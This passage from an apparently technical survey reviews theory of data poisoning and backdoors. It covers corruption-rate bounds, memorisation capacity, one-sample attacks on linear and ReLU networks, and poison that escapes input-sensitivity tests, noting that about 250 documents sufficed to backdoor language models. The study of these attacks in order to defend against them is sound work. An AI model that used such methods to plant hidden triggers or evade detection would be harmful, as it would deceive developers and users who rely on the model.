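The theorems also take the corruption rate η as given, and a developer who collects data from the web doesn't know it. But the developer can use the bound to calculate the highest η they can tolerate. If the network mislabels 0.5 percent of the file and the developer can accept at most 2 percent error on the honest sample, then η can be as high as 1.5 percent, or 750 of 50,000 images. The developer may be able to judge whether an adversary has enough access to place that many.

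The clean distribution is harder to define. For the food company, it is the distribution of real batches. But the developer of a language model trains it on text from many sources, and users then send requests that differ from that text. There may be no single distribution on which to measure the error, and so no trusted supply of the genuine inputs that the learner with error η needs.

### Low average error with a working backdoor

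Suppose a developer could meet all of these assumptions and had a network with error at most η + ε, where η is 1 percent and ε is 0.1 percent. One genuine input in a million contains the trigger, and the network is wrong on every one of them. This adds 0.0001 percent to the average error, while the guarantee allows 1.1 percent, or 11,000 times as much. In the earlier example of 300 poisoned pages among 10 million, η is only 0.003 percent, but even with ε at zero the guarantee allows 30 times the error that the trigger causes. Testing on random genuine inputs doesn't help much either, since a 95 percent chance of including one with the trigger requires about 3 million inputs.

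Theorems that limit average error in terms of the corrupted fraction η can be right even though experiments found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models across a wide range of training set sizes. Adding clean text lowers η, and with it the limit on average error, but the training documents that contain the trigger are all still corrupted, however large the training set is.

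By the same reasoning, extra clean text should help when the trigger also occurs in ordinary writing. If one genuine document in 100,000 contains the trigger, a set of 10 million has 100 of them, and 250 poisoned documents make up 71 percent of all documents with the trigger. In a set of a billion, the same 250 make up only 2.4 percent. (This is a prediction from counting. The experiments with 250 documents used a trigger that ordinary text doesn't contain.)

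### Room for a second rule

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) turn this idea into a theorem about which classes of rules can contain a backdoor. They look for a rule in the class that is right on all genuine inputs but gives the adversary's answer on inputs with the trigger. More generally, they count how many separate groups of irrelevant inputs the class can label in every possible way without changing any answer on genuine data, and call this number the memorisation capacity.

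The company's cut-offs have a capacity of zero because genuine readings cover the whole scale, and only a cut-off at 50 is right about all of them. Suppose each record also has a comment code that is always 0 in genuine records, and the company uses linear rules on both numbers. The rule "spoiled if the reading minus 100 times the code is at least 50" is right about every genuine batch, but it passes anything with code 1. A supplier can steer ERM towards such a rule by adding spoiled batches with code 1 and the label "fine", since no genuine record contradicts them.

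Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible if the capacity for inputs that the adversary's triggers can produce is at least 1, and impossible if it is 0. When an attack is possible, the number of poisoned samples that suffices is of order

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε,

where d is the VC dimension, ε is the share of trigger inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. The size of the clean set doesn't appear. For the company's linear rules, d is 3. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, about 60 records are enough, ignoring constants, whether the file has a thousand honest records or a billion.

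The theorem supports the experimental finding that extra clean data may not help, but it doesn't explain the number 250. For a class with a VC dimension in the millions, it would give a figure in the tens of millions. The proof also assumes exact ERM, two labels that each cover at least 2 percent of inputs, no labelling errors, and an adversary who knows the true rule and the clean distribution. Language modelling meets almost none of these conditions. But the adversary doesn't always need to know the distribution. Manoj and Blum show that a random direction works as a trigger for linear rules with many more input dimensions than the genuine data effectively use.

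They also prove that an algorithm that removes enough of the poison can be turned into one that learns a rule resistant to every allowed trigger, as long as poison makes up less than about a third of the training set. The reverse also holds if poison makes up less than about a sixth. If no rule in the class resists all the allowed triggers on the training set, the learner can reject the set as poisoned. But the learner has to know which triggers are allowed and find the best rule against the worst of them, a problem that is infeasible to solve exactly for most networks. In a small test on handwritten digits, the training loss under worst-case changes to the inputs rose with the share of poison, as predicted.

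### When one sample is enough

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned training sample can be enough for a backdoor attack on linear models and on simple ReLU networks, whose units output zero when their input is negative. The proof originally covered networks with two layers, and a 2026 revision extends it to any number of layers.

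Their adversary chooses a random direction in input space and never sees the training samples. When inputs have many dimensions, clean samples are almost at right angles to this direction, so each shifts the model only slightly along it. If no clean sample is longer than R, and none has a cosine above τ with the chosen direction, the combined shift from n samples is at most nτR, so one poisoned sample somewhat longer than nτR outweighs them all. To trigger the backdoor, the adversary adds a multiple of the poisoned sample to an input.

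For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, τ is about 0.09, so the proof requires a poisoned sample about 4,400 times as long as the longest clean one. Any check on the range of inputs would catch that. Much shorter samples worked in the experiments. On CIFAR-10, in a task separating vehicles from animals, the poisoned sample was no longer than the longest clean image, and the backdoor worked on every test image. However, the trigger was about four times as long as the longest image and probably wouldn't fit within normal pixel values. Peinemann and colleagues chose not to study whether a filter would detect the poison.

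If the honest data don't vary at all in some direction, as with the company's comment code, the length a linear model needs no longer depends on n. The poisoned linear model then gives exactly the same answers on clean inputs as a clean one, so no test on clean inputs can detect the backdoor.

The theorem for networks requires stronger assumptions. The layers must be extremely wide, the weights must stay close to their random starting values, and the adversary must know the size of the training set and how the developer trains. Ignoring constants, data that fill a 100-dimensional ball require about 1.6 billion units per layer at a precision of 0.1, while the widest layer in the experiments had 2,048. The network also can't have biases, the constants that most networks add at each unit. Without them, doubling an input doubles the output, so the adversary can strengthen the trigger until it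 determines the answer.

An adversary has less freedom with text, because they can choose the words on a poisoned page but can't scale up the numbers the model uses to represent each word. The theorem is therefore consistent with experiments in which 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor in a language model.

### Poison that leaves little trace

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, asks when a backdoor can work without making the model unusually sensitive to small changes in the input. The proofs concern kernel ridge regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to each training sample and serves as a mathematical model of very wide networks. Suppose m of n training samples are nearly identical copies of a poisoned input. They move the output at the trigger by roughly a share

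m/(nλ + m)

of the adversary's target value, where λ sets how strongly the learner penalises complicated fits. With 50,000 samples and a λ of 0.001, 50 copies move the output by half of the target value and 450 copies by nine tenths.

In Granziol's result, the fraction of poisoned samples matters, because doubling both m and n changes nothing. But in the linear models of Peinemann and colleagues, one poisoned sample can be enough at any n. Granziol's penalty grows with the size of the training set, while theirs stays fixed. Whether the count or the fraction matters may depend partly on this choice of penalty, though neither paper draws that conclusion.

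Some defences look for directions in which a small change to the input has an outsized effect on the loss. In Granziol's model, the sensitivity at the trigger is (r²/ℓ⁴) times the square of the shift in output, where r is the distance from the trigger input to the poisoned copies and ℓ is the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. If r is a tenth of ℓ, the attack keeps more than 99 percent of its effect, but the sensitivity is only a hundredth of what the same shift would produce at r = ℓ. This hides the poison from tests of input sensitivity, though a record of who supplied each sample could still reveal it.

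Granziol proposes penalising sensitivity during training as a defence, and proves that this makes the model fit its training data less well. Granziol calls the trade-off unavoidable, but the proof covers only this penalty. Granziol also claims that the penalty makes it harder for poison to go undetected because it increases ℓ. This seems backwards, because poison goes undetected when r is small compared with ℓ, and a larger ℓ makes that easier.

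The experiments give the defence better support. In 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a stronger penalty reduced the attack's success but always lowered accuracy on clean test images. Combining the penalty with random cropping and flipping of the training images greatly increased the share of the training data that an attack had to poison. Cropping and flipping alone did not stop the attack.

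### Checklist for a trained network

| Guarantee | Does it transfer? | Condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A secret shuffle takes away a supplier's control over the order | Yes | The developer draws the seed after the data are final, and nobody tampers with storage or loading |
| A 64-bit seed does almost as well as a full shuffle | Yes | The software's shuffles must be as good as randomly drawn ones |
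| A vote over separate parts certifies a prediction | Yes | The models share no pre-training or preprocessing that poison could reach |
| Weighted majority has low regret against the best of several finished networks | Yes | Low regret on false labels doesn't mean low error on clean inputs |
| A random subsample behaves like independent draws | In part | Holds for small subsamples, and the poison remains |
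| Subsampling cancels the advantage of an adversary who has read the data | In part | Needs enormous samples and an existing guarantee against an oblivious adversary |
| ERM's error is at most 2η | In part | Training error plus η limits error on the honest sample, but new inputs need a trusted test set |
| Filtering gradients limits the harm from poison | In part | The average honest gradient is small, which can also be true of a bad network |
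| A backdoor needs spare capacity | In part | Proved for exact ERM with error-free labels, and large networks probably have capacity to spare |
| One poisoned sample can plant a backdoor | In part | Works in small networks, but the proof needs extreme width and no biases |
| Poison can escape tests of input sensitivity | In part | Proved for kernel regression, with similar behaviour in image networks |
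| The robustification lemma limits failures on every sequence | No | The factor is far too large for images or documents |
| A randomised learner reaches an error of 3η/2 or η | No | Needs exact ERM and thousands of training runs or more, and an error of η also needs trusted inputs |
| Ahlswede's dichotomy gives either no protection or full protection | No | It concerns two parties who communicate, and a learner has no such partner |
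| Low average error rules out a backdoor | No | Trigger inputs can be too rare to affect the average |
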